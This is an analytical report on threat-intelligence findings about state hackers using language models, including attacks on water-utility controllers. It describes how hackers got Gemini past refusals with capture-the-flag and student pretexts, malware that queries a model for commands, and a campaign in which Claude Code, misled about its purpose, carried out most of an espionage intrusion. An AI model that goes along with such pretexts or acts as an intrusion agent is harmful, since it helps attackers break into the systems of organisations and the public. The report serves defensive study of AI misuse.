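# Threat-intelligence reports on state hackers using language models against infrastructure targets

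## How AI companies and investigators observe state hackers

A threat-intelligence report describes hackers that a company or government agency has observed, including their methods, their targets and who they probably work for. Security firms have long written such reports from evidence left on victims' computers. Since February 2024, the companies that make large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have written them too, because some of their users turned out to be hackers. Some of these are state hackers, groups that work for a government or that analysts judge to do so. They also appear in the reports as state-affiliated actors or advanced persistent threats (APTs).

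Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released the first findings together. Google and Anthropic, which make Gemini and Claude, have since published their own. A few of the hackers in these reports were interested in infrastructure such as water and electricity. In 2026, industrial-security firms and US agencies added evidence from industrial controllers that hackers had targeted and from attacked utilities, including the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico.

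### From a suspicious account to a published case

An AI company's report usually starts with a suspicious account. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. It then summarised what each account had done and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques that the security industry uses as a common vocabulary. The company recorded 13,873 actions, covering 482 techniques.

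A prompt, the text a user types into a model, rarely reveals who typed it, so OpenAI has relied on outside sources to help identify state hackers. At the time of the first report, Microsoft was tracking more than 300 hacking groups, 160 of them state groups, by the servers and online identities they used. It gave OpenAI information it had collected from known hacker infrastructure, which OpenAI could use to look for misuse of its own platform. The attribution, the judgement of who is behind an operation, therefore rested largely on what Microsoft already knew about the groups. OpenAI also used an outside source when it tied a set of accounts to CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard (IRGC) and known for attacks on industrial controllers. OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024) credits the match to a "credible source" without naming it, so outsiders cannot check that link.

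Without a tip of this kind, investigators have to work from hints in the conversations. Two OpenAI reports on other kinds of misuse give examples. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a report on propaganda, cites prompts in Simplified Chinese, the use of VPNs (services that hide a user's location) and vocabulary typical of China's public security system. Investigators still could not say which institution the users belonged to. In a case from *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), users wrote emails in the name of a Hong Kong company, but prompted in the script used in mainland China and mostly during mainland business hours. A careful operator could fake any one of these signs, but faking all of them for months is harder, so analysts look for several at once.

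The company then bans the accounts, may share its findings with partners, and publishes some of the cases. OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, including networks of scammers and propagandists as well as hackers (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025).

Companies publish only some of the cases they find. Microsoft called its published groups a sample, chosen to illustrate the techniques that the industry most needed to track. Anthropic picked its 832 accounts from a larger number of banned ones because it had enough detail about them to fill in the catalogue, so accounts that had asked only a couple of vague questions were unlikely to be included. The totals therefore don't show how common such use is, especially among state hackers, since the 832 accounts cover malicious hacking in general. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts rated as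 medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year, but they allow that better detection may explain part of the rise.

### From office computers to pumps

A water or power company runs two kinds of computer system. Its information technology (IT) handles data such as email, customer bills and engineering drawings. Its operational technology (OT) runs physical processes. NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT as any programmable system that interacts with the physical environment, which includes building automation and transport systems as well as waterworks.

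In a waterworks, equipment such as pumps and valves is often directly controlled by a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC). It might read the level in a tank and start a pump when the level drops. Its instructions are commonly in ladder logic, a graphical programming language in which each rule forms one rung of a ladder. Operators read values and change settings on a panel called a human-machine interface (HMI). They use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software to monitor and control equipment at many sites from a distance.

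*Recent Cyber Attacks on US Infrastructure Underscore Vulnerability of Critical US Systems* (2024), from the US intelligence office CTIIC, diagrams an attacker's route from the internet to the HMI, then through SCADA and the PLC to the equipment. Attackers commonly get onto that route in two ways. Utilities often connect their control systems to the office network, so a hacker who breaks into the office network may be able to move across to the control systems. Other times, a utility has put a controller directly on the internet so that staff can reach it remotely, and a hacker can bypass the office network.

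Stealing data from a water utility is different from changing what its pumps do. A hacker who copies customer records or drawings from an office server has committed a serious breach and may have learned something useful for later, but the water keeps flowing. To alter the flow, the hacker has to reach the control equipment, change a setting or program in a way that matters, and get past the alarms and the staff who can take over by hand.

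Some operations fall between the two. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking network, breached dozens of American infrastructure organisations to gain lasting access for future attacks, according to The Cipher Brief's *Cyber threat to US critical infrastructure*. This was preparation for sabotage, and the article reports no physical effect. In January 2024, a pro-Russian hacktivist group tampered with pumps and alarms at two Texas water facilities, and storage tanks overfilled. CTIIC mentions no data theft in the Texas incident. Officials fear worse attacks, in which hackers stop the pumps that supply drinking water or reprogram its chemical treatment, according to Levy (2024), in *If you told me to list 10 things that would go wrong*.

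### Aliquippa and County Mayo

Two attacks from late 2023, before any of the AI companies' reports, show what hackers could already do to water systems.

On 25 November 2023, hackers disabled a PLC at a pumping station of the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, which serves about 22,000 people near Pittsburgh. The station regulates water pressure for two townships. An alarm went off, crews switched to manual operation, and customers noticed nothing, though Levy adds that not every water authority has a manual backup. WaterWorld's *Aliquippa, Pennsylvania suffers cyberattack on booster station PLC* quotes the authority's chairman as saying that the hackers did not reach the treatment plant. In remarks reprinted by Government Technology, he said the pump's computer network was separate from the main one and miles away.

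The hackers chose the controller because its manufacturer, Unitronics, is Israeli. They left a message on the screen declaring all Israeli-made equipment a target of CyberAv3ngers. Aliquippa was one of many victims. According to *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), a joint advisory from the FBI and other US and allied agencies, updated in December 2024, the group compromised at least 75 devices in the United States between November 2023 and January 2024, including at least 34 in water and wastewater systems.

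The hackers reached the devices over the internet and logged in with the manufacturer's default password or, where none was set, without a password. They replaced the ladder logic with a file that had no inputs or outputs, so the controller no longer did its job. They also renamed the devices and changed connection settings, which kept the owners from repairing them remotely. The FBI and its partners warned that such access could open the way to deeper physical effects. It was unknown whether the hackers had wanted or achieved any, according to the December 2023 version of *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors*, an advisory posted by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

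About 160 households on a small private water scheme in County Mayo, on Ireland's west coast, had no water for two days in December 2023, an Irish government spokesperson told The Record for its article *Two-day water outage in remote Irish region caused by pro-Iran hackers*. The spokesperson blamed a vulnerability in one type of PLC, which hackers were exploiting worldwide, and saw no sign that they had singled out Ireland. The equipment was again from Unitronics. The flaw that CISA listed for these controllers that month, CVE-2023-6448, is their default password, and the manufacturer responded with a software update that makes users change the password.

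The same group attacked the same make of controller with very different results for the public. The difference probably had more to do with the sites, and with whether someone could run the pumps by hand, than with the hackers' skill.

These attacks did not require a language model. A default password is in the product's manual, and free tools can find exposed devices. ChatGPT had been public for a year, and one of the hackers may have consulted it, but the campaign did not depend on it. Any later claim that a model helped hackers attack a PLC has to be compared with these attacks.

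### What each observer can see

An AI company has the prompts and the model's outputs. When hackers question a chatbot, these records show what they wanted to know but little about what they did with the answers. In OpenAI's 2026 account of a romance scam, the main evidence was the scammers' own inputs, and the company could not verify how much money they had taken. The same problem arises when a hacker types that an intrusion worked, because the claim may be false. The FBI and its partners note that several of CyberAv3ngers' public claims to have broken into Israeli infrastructure were false.

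An AI company sees more of an operation when the hackers use its model as an agent, connecting it to tools so that it carries out a series of steps itself. The commands and the replies from the victim's machines then pass through the model, as they did in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The company still sees only the part of the operation that ran through its own service.

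It is hard to know how much hackers do outside an AI company's view, but there are signs that it is a good deal. OpenAI observed in October 2025 that hackers and propagandists increasingly appear to use several models for one job. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how they hide their access, using intermediary services that provide anonymous use of premium models and automated systems that register one account after another. A model that hackers run on their own computers leaves no record with any AI company. One user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement described propaganda operations that relied on locally installed Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. The same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against a Japanese politician, and ChatGPT refused. OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead anyway only because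 the user came back some weeks later with a status report to polish.

Investigators at a victim organization start with what the hackers left behind, such as altered controllers, malicious programs and login records. They can use this evidence to find out what the hackers damaged and how they got in. They can seldom tell whether the hackers used a language model, or which one, because a model's advice leaves no trace on the victim's systems. If a hacker asks a chatbot for a default password and types it in, the login looks the same as if the password had come from a manual.

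A program's code can also show signs that a language model wrote it. In a May 2026 case involving criminals, Google Threat Intelligence Group examined a program that exploited a previously unknown flaw in a system-administration tool. The code contained long, textbook-style comments and a made-up severity score, the kind of detail language models invent. The analysts had high confidence that the criminals had used a model to find the flaw and write the program. They did not believe the model was Gemini, and they did not identify it. The inference from style is reasonable, but a hacker could remove much of the evidence by deleting the comments.

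Google is better placed than most to observe state hackers because its reports combine activity on Gemini with investigations at victims by Mandiant, its incident-response business. The latest report from Google Threat Intelligence Group, dated 16 November 2026, also covers the misuse of other companies' tools.

### Five questions for every case

Because the evidence is so uneven, it helps to ask the same questions about every case, including whether a state is behind it. Sympathy with a government is not enough to show this. US intelligence calls the Texas attackers pro-Russian hacktivists, but describes CyberAv3ngers as affiliated with the IRGC, an armed force of the Iranian state. A report should give both the grounds for its attribution and a level of confidence, but many give only the level of confidence.

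A question about industrial routers in some country shows interest in infrastructure, not an attack on a particular utility. Hackers who break into a utility's office network have attacked an infrastructure company, but not necessarily its operational technology (OT).

The model's role can range from answering questions to writing or repairing code to carrying out the intrusion as an agent. Reports tend to conflate this role with how dangerous the hackers were. Guru and colleagues' risk score, for instance, assigns up to 35 points for the user's intent and skill, up to 35 for what the model and its interface could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. A high total may be a sensible reason to ban someone quickly, but it does not show that the activity affected a victim.

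An attack can progress through five stages: reconnaissance (gathering information about a target), entry into office IT, entry into operational technology (OT), a change to a controller, and a physical effect. The attack in Aliquippa reached the fourth stage and disrupted the automatic control of a pump. The attack in County Mayo reached the fifth and cut off people's water.

The hardest thing to judge is uplift, which is how much more hackers achieve with a model than they would have achieved without it. Nobody can observe what they would have achieved without the model, so the reports estimate it, usually by comparing the model with a search engine or a free tool. A chatbot that supplies a default password gives almost no uplift by that test. But the test suits single answers better than whole operations. A model that does nothing new could still let a small group attack more sites in a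 week, or let people with less training do the work. In October 2025, OpenAI distinguished between moving faster and gaining a new offensive capability. Greater speed alone might increase the danger to a utility with an exposed controller and a default password.

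## What state hackers asked chatbots

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI named five state hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models, and disabled their accounts. The groups' names come from Microsoft, which uses one weather word for each country: Blizzard for Russia, Typhoon for China, Sleet for North Korea and Sandstorm for Iran.

| Group | Works for | What it used the models for |
|---|---|---|
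| Forest Blizzard | Russia (military intelligence) | Research on satellites and radar, basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on North Korea, drafting phishing emails, understanding published software flaws |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran (probably the IRGC) | Phishing emails, code for apps and websites, ways to evade antivirus software |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on technologies and flaws, scripts, translation, commands for use after a break-in |
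| Salmon Typhoon | China | Questions about intelligence agencies, individuals and regional politics, fixing code, technical translation |

Most of the requests were for ordinary desk work. Crimson Sandstorm had a model write phishing emails, which try to trick the recipient into opening a malicious link or file. One posed as a message from an international development agency, and another was meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the hackers had built. Salmon Typhoon used a model much like a search engine. When the group asked for help with code that looked malicious, the model declined.

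The two companies had seen no "particularly novel or unique" attack techniques, and no significant attacks that used the models they monitored. Microsoft described AI as another productivity tool for hackers. It was judging the models of 2023, which could answer questions and draft short programs but could not run an intrusion.

Only Forest Blizzard asked about subjects related to infrastructure. Its questions covered satellite communication protocols, radar imaging and specific technical parameters. Microsoft interpreted them as an attempt to learn in depth what satellites can do, and thought the research might relate to conventional military operations in Ukraine. It did not report that the group had used the answers to break into a satellite operator.

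None of the prompts that Microsoft describes mentions a power company, a waterworks or an industrial controller, although its description of Charcoal Typhoon's technical research is too general to rule this out. Microsoft's report also lists targets from each group's earlier campaigns, which are separate from the prompts. These include energy companies for Forest Blizzard, and oil and gas firms and communications infrastructure for Charcoal Typhoon.

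### CyberAv3ngers and industrial equipment

CyberAv3ngers, the group behind the Aliquippa attack, asked directly about industrial equipment, according to the case OpenAI published in October 2024. OpenAI listed 17 requests, sorted mostly by categories Microsoft had introduced in February. Six were for reconnaissance, two for help with scripts, three for vulnerability research, two for disguising code so that security software would miss it, and four for work after a break-in.

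Six of the 17 requests concern industrial equipment or power companies. The users asked which industrial routers are common in Jordan, and asked for lists of the country's electricity companies, contractors and common PLCs. They asked which industrial protocols and ports can connect to the internet. They also asked for the default logins for a Hirschmann industrial router and a Tridium Niagara device, which is common in building automation.

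In the remaining industrial request, which came closest to the equipment itself, the hackers asked for a program that communicates over Modbus, a protocol many PLCs use. Such a program can read values from a controller and, if nothing blocks it, write new ones. But engineers routinely do this with free software, and OpenAI does not say whether the hackers ran their version against a real device.

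The other eleven requests would suit almost any hacker. All four in the post-break-in category are about getting passwords out of computers, which helps an intruder move through an office network. In 2023 the group had logged in directly to PLCs exposed on the internet. These requests may mean that it was also considering reaching PLCs through office networks, but they may equally have had nothing to do with utilities.

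OpenAI's list is only a selection of the group's requests. For instance, the company mentions an apparent interest in Central Europe, but none of the 17 entries reflects it. OpenAI does not give the number of accounts or prompts, the dates or the model's replies. A third of the entries concern industrial equipment, but the same may not be true of the group's use as a whole. Without dates, readers also cannot tell whether the questions came before or after the attack on Aliquippa.

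OpenAI wrote only that the accounts "appear to belong" to CyberAv3ngers, based on information from an unnamed "credible source". The questions fit a group known for trying default passwords on controllers, but they would fit an imitator, or another group with the same interests, nearly as well. The mention of Jordan is slightly surprising, since CyberAv3ngers typically attacks infrastructure associated with Israel, the United States or Ireland. The attribution is plausible, but it depends much more on the source than on the questions.

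OpenAI concluded that its models had given the group only "limited, incremental capabilities" that it could have got from public tools without AI. The attacks of late 2023 support this, since default or missing passwords had been enough to get in. The group had not shown that it could alter a physical process in a controlled way, as opposed to knocking out the controller. To do that, hackers have to know which value governs a pump or a chemical feed at a particular plant, and which alarms will sound. The group did not ask for this information in any of its 17 requests.

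The conclusion is less certain about the range of products the hackers could target and how fast they could work. In the 2023 campaign, the group attacked one manufacturer's controllers. Its prompts covered products from several others, and OpenAI said the hackers might try to exploit these next. The model may have saved the hackers time, for instance by helping debug their code, but OpenAI gives no estimate. OpenAI also had an interest in finding that its product had done little harm, and outsiders cannot check that finding because the company kept the model's replies private.

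### What Google found on Gemini in 2024

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) covers many more hackers. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the research took place during 2024. Google matched technical signals left by state groups it already tracked with activity on its own platforms. Analysts, helped by a language model, then reviewed the groups' prompts to the Gemini web application. Google did not need a tip like the one OpenAI received, but its method misses state hackers whom it does not know or cannot recognise.

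Google found state-sponsored groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini. They included over ten from Iran, 20 from China and nine from North Korea, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Gemini AI Successfully Defends Against Hackers*. SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* gives the total in its headline, but those three countries alone account for about 40 groups, so the true figure must be well above that.

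Iranian groups used Gemini most, even though more Chinese groups appeared in the data. One group, APT42, accounted for over 30% of the Iranian use. It worked on phishing campaigns, researched defence experts and organisations, and asked for a list of critical software flaws from 2023. Google compared the Chinese groups' prompts to those of an IT administrator trying to automate routine tasks, but some of the tasks were for moving deeper into a network they had broken into. North Korean groups drafted cover letters, probably to help place undercover IT workers in Western companies. Russian groups used Gemini little, mainly to rework existing malware.

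Google writes in its summary that hackers researched "potential infrastructure", by which it means servers and free hosting from which to run their own operations. The targets in its overview of reconnaissance are mainly military, defence and government organisations, along with IT service providers. No water or power company appears there, although North Korean groups researched companies in several unspecified sectors. Some Iranian prompts were about flaws in internet-connected devices, a tool for breaking into routers, and jamming satellite signals. A utility might own a vulnerable router, but so do most offices and homes, and Google placed the questions about jamming with other research on warfare.

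A few hackers tried to jailbreak Gemini, which means wording a prompt so that the model does something it would normally refuse. They pasted in publicly available jailbreak prompts and added requests for malicious code. Google reported that these attempts failed. One group asked for a tool to flood a website with traffic, received a refusal and abandoned the session. Because the hackers made so little effort, their failure is weak evidence of how well Gemini would have resisted a determined attempt.

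Overall, Google found that the hackers had become more productive but had not developed novel capabilities. It compared Gemini to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two toolkits that skilled hackers already use, and thought that less skilled hackers could also learn from Gemini. Google did expect some uplift, with hackers working faster and in greater volume.

### How Google's verdict changed

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that hackers had gone beyond using AI to save time and had begun to deploy malware that queries a language model while it runs. The main example involving state hackers was PROMPTSTEAL, which Google found the Russian group APT28 using against Ukraine in June. APT28 is largely the same as the group Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard.

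PROMPTSTEAL posed as an image generator. While the victim used it, the program sent prompts to Qwen, an openly available Chinese model hosted on the platform Hugging Face. The model wrote Windows commands to collect information about the computer and copy documents. PROMPTSTEAL ran the commands without any check and sent the results to the hackers.

The 2024 study could not have found this, because it covered only prompts to Gemini, whereas the November report drew on everything Google knew about current threats. But Google had been analysing malware for years, and this was the first time it had seen any query a language model in a live operation, so the hackers had probably done something new. It is doubtful that this helped them much, since they could have written the same commands into the program in advance, as malware authors normally do.

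Google listed five malware families that used AI in some way. It had seen three of them in real operations and named a state behind only one, PROMPTSTEAL. Joyce, vice-president of Google Threat Intelligence, described the shift more mildly in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, writing that hackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware. That description fits the evidence better.

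In November 2025, Google still concluded that Gemini itself was giving hackers productivity gains, but they had become better at persuading it to help despite its safeguards. A group linked to China asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a system the group had already compromised, and Gemini refused. The group then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, in which security specialists hack practice systems, and Gemini gave it information it could use in the attack. The group later used the same pretext for other tasks. Google's wider scope cannot explain the hackers' improvement, because the evidence again came from Gemini prompts.

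An Iranian group, TEMP.Zagros, posed as a student working on a final project. It asked for help with a script that revealed the address of its control server and an encryption key, which Google used to disrupt the group's campaign.

By February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group could connect some prompts to later attacks. UNC6418, a group whose backers Google has not identified, used Gemini to look for login details and email addresses. Shortly afterwards it targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Hackers may well have acted on Gemini's answers in 2024 too, so part of the change was how much Google could see. The Chinese group APT31 directed Gemini to analyse the results of vulnerability tests against specific American targets, which Google does not name.

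Google still found that no state group had achieved "breakthrough capabilities" that would fundamentally change the threat. This is a weaker claim than the January 2025 finding of no "novel capabilities", since a capability can be novel without being a breakthrough.

A notice dated March 2026 at the top of Microsoft's original report directs readers to the company's new research, *AI as tradecraft*, on how hackers "operationalize" AI. In 2024, Microsoft had written of "early-stage, incremental moves".

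In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a move towards "industrial-scale" use. Google was now drawing on Mandiant's investigations at victim organisations as well as on Gemini data, but the prompting itself had also grown. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. Google judged that the group could not practically manage so many exploits without AI, which is a much stronger claim about how much AI helps hackers than any in the 2024 study. Another group, UNC2814, had Gemini play a security expert while the group looked for flaws in devices such as TP-Link routers. Google did not connect that research to utilities.

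Google Threat Intelligence Group published its next report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, in September 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, describes a Chinese espionage group that wanted Gemini's help to design an automated framework that would observe a target's network, reason about what to do and carry out tasks such as scanning. In a separate case, hackers who had broken into a cloud system used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. Mitchell does not say that a state was behind the theft. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Google regarded all this as an incremental shift, not a sudden jump to fully autonomous attacks.

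One Chinese case in the September report also shows why prompt records may become less useful. The group UNC6508, which targets American academic, medical and military research, ran an open model inside its victims' cloud systems, according to Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals*. This gave the hackers free computing power and avoided the records that using a commercial model would have left.

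In November 2026, Google reported what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish without a human. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the system, which Google calls exploit_agent, uses several AI agents to compare the code of widely used software before and after a security update. The agents infer which flaw the update fixed, then write a program to exploit it and run it automatically.

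This was an advance on anything in the 2024 study, but Google did not attribute it to a state. Google had found Russian-language comments in the code, and data from a server the hackers had used pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Otto mentions no utility among the targets in the report. The state activity he describes is more modest. A group linked to China was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage.

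Google also has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Its post accompanying the report, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), promotes a security product that uses Gemini for defence. The report contains some evidence that more AI-written attack code does not always lead to more successful attacks. On 21 October, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

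## Intrusions carried out by AI agents

Anthropic (2025) described a nine-month hacking campaign against Vietnam in its August threat report. The hackers, whom the company judged to be Chinese, appeared to have compromised major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. Anthropic called the targets critical infrastructure.

The hackers ran this campaign themselves, but they used Claude for more than answering questions. It wrote tools to scan Vietnamese internet addresses, helped to crack passwords and analysed the results to plan the hackers' next moves inside a network. Claude assisted with 12 of the 14 tactics in the ATT&CK catalogue. That figure counts the kinds of task it helped with and doesn't measure how much of the work it did.

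Anthropic thought the hackers were probably collecting intelligence. An agricultural management system could be anything from a land register to software that controls irrigation, and Anthropic did not specify which. It reported no change to any equipment. It based its attribution on the hackers' use of Chinese, their methods and how their targets matched Chinese interests in Southeast Asia, and it gave no level of confidence.

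### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which hackers used its model to do most of the hands-on work. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

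The group used Claude Code, a programming tool that can run commands as well as write them. The hackers built a software framework in which Claude divided an attack into small technical tasks and gave them to other copies of itself. The framework connected these agents to ordinary hacking tools such as network scanners and password crackers. It also recorded each attack's progress so work could resume after a break.

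Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, the human operators chose a target and entered it into the framework. They also misrepresented their purpose to the model, which had been trained to refuse such work.

Claude carried out the second phase, reconnaissance, with very little guidance. It examined several organisations at once and listed hundreds of services that might offer a way in. At one organisation the hackers had penetrated, it mapped the internal network and picked out valuable systems such as databases.

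In the third phase, Claude looked for vulnerabilities, and wrote and tested programs to exploit them. It then reported to an operator, who decided whether to go ahead. In Anthropic's example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Guru and colleagues later added that Claude had got into one victim's cloud systems through a public web server with a flaw that let outsiders pass commands through it.

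After an operator approved the fourth phase, Claude collected passwords and digital keys inside the network, tested which systems they opened, and used them to move further into it. The operators reviewed what it had collected and decided whether to enter particularly sensitive systems.

The fifth phase was data theft. Claude searched databases, sorted what it found by likely intelligence value and, in one example, created a hidden account that the hackers could use to return. The operators approved the final selection. Anthropic's accounts seem to differ on who then took the data out. In November 2025 the company listed downloading the results among Claude's autonomous actions, but Guru and colleagues write that a human directed the final download to the hackers' machine.

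Anthropic counts record-keeping as the sixth phase, although it went on throughout. Claude kept files on the stolen logins, the systems it had found and the progress of each attack, so one operator could easily take over from another. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

The model often made mistakes, such as reporting logins that did not work and presenting publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It would probably be a larger obstacle in a control system, because a wrong value sent to a pump could set off an alarm and alert the staff, whereas a wrong password usually leads only to a failed login.

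The initial targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The confirmed victims Anthropic describes include technology companies and government agencies. Chemical manufacturers have operational technology (OT), but Anthropic did not report that the hackers got into a chemical manufacturer, or that Claude looked for industrial controllers anywhere. The aim was espionage, and the attacks got as far as office and cloud systems.

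Guru and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the group had compromised "critical infrastructure targets", a phrase that does not appear in the November report. The phrase could describe the same victims, since the US government counts information technology, finance and chemicals among its critical infrastructure sectors. It does not necessarily mean that Anthropic had discovered an attack on a utility.

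### What the 80 to 90% measures

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the campaign's tactical work (scanning, exploiting, searching and sorting) and human operators did the remaining 10 to 20%. The examples in the report are roughly consistent with this. An operator who spends ten minutes reviewing an hour of the model's work, or twenty minutes reviewing two hours, accounts for about 14% of the total time.

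The 80 to 90% figure measures labour, and humans made most of the important decisions. Anthropic's summary of the same title puts the number of these decisions at perhaps four to six per hacking campaign. It also applies the percentage to "the campaign" as a whole, a broader claim than one about tactical work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part had been building the framework, which humans did. The percentage seems to leave out that work, which Anthropic would have had trouble including because it could see only what passed through Claude.

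Anthropic derived the estimate from the number, speed and pattern of requests. It argued that their speed proved the model was acting autonomously. The speed shows that nobody typed each request by hand, but not how many of the choices the model made and how many the hackers had written into their framework beforehand.

Anthropic's summary, published on 13 November, gave the AI's speed as thousands of requests per second. The next day Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The first version of the full report already had the lower figure, so the mistake did not affect its analysis. But most people were likely to read the summary, where the wrong figure made the attack sound hundreds of times faster than it was.

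The two documents also differ on attribution. The first version of the full report calls the group Chinese and state-sponsored without qualification, while the summary presents this as an assessment held with high confidence. Neither gives the grounds, but Klein described some of them to CyberScoop. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence that he could not disclose.

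The infrastructure overlap is probably the best of this evidence, but outsiders cannot check it. Activity during office hours suggests salaried staff but doesn't show who pays them. China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

### The dispute over the report

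Security specialists complained most about what Anthropic had left out. Threat-intelligence reports normally include indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for on their own networks. The November report had none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that it contained nothing defenders could act on. A specialist who goes by djnn said in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* that little of it was verifiable, since Anthropic had not named the tools or described the stolen information.

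Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other partners. This may have protected some potential victims, but it did not help anyone else test Anthropic's account. No victim had come forward, and Jeremy Kirk, a cyber analyst quoted in Information Age's *World's first large-scale cyberattack executed by AI*, wanted to hear from one of the 30 organisations. SC Media noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution.

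The Stack pointed out that another company, the security firm Volexity, had published more. In October 2025, Volexity included indicators in its report on a different group, which had suspected links to China and which it believed was using language models.

Other critics doubted that the model had been as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said the case looked more like advanced automation and that existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but likely overstated. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still could not tell which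 tasks AI had accelerated or how often humans had needed to step in.

Easterly's point is difficult to answer from the November report because Anthropic published no logs and no comparison with a campaign run by people. The nearest thing to a measure of uplift is Klein's estimate that the work would have taken a team of about ten, and he did not explain how he arrived at it. SC Media calculated a success rate of roughly 10 to 17% and asked whether this reflected good defences or the limits of the method. The rate cannot settle that question or Easterly's point without figures for how often human hackers fail against similar targets.

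Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf", and that defenders already had ways to detect them. Anthropic itself had said that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Beaumont's objection is a good argument against treating the attacks as technically new, but not against the claim that a few people could now run many of them at once. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks "trivial" but was worried by how much the AI had coordinated them.

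Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt". Anthropic did have something to gain, since it argued in the same report that defenders need Claude because attackers can misuse it. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta had released open models. The report was not purely flattering to Anthropic, which had to admit that hackers had used its product to break into government agencies.

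Some observers also found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American service whose owner could watch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the work and the hackers accepted the risk of losing their accounts. Anthropic's later reports make this more likely, because they describe several other groups that did the same.

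### What the study of 832 accounts added

In a June 2026 study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues answered some of the critics' questions about how the agents had worked. They described what kind of machine GTG-1002 ran Claude Code on, where it found digital keys, and how it adapted to unexpected systems. They did not publish indicators that would let outsiders trace the group. The new details came from the same company and records as the original account, so they did not independently confirm it.

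In the study, GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the higher score to how the group linked the techniques into one operation that the model could carry forward.

Most of the other hackers used Claude to prepare attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used it to develop malware and only 54 used it to move from one system to another inside a network. An intruder in a utility's office network would have to move this way to reach the control systems. Guru and colleagues do not report how many of the 54 were state hackers, or whether any tried to reach industrial equipment.

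### Two groups in the September 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) dates the report's release to 10 September. Anthropic included technical indicators for several groups, which partly addressed the main complaint about the November report.

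Anthropic found the methods and targets of one of these groups, GTG-20006, consistent with Russian state espionage. It said this attribution also fit public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, another Russian group that Microsoft tracks. Anthropic named the group's malware and noted that Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July, so outsiders can check much more than they could with GTG-1002.

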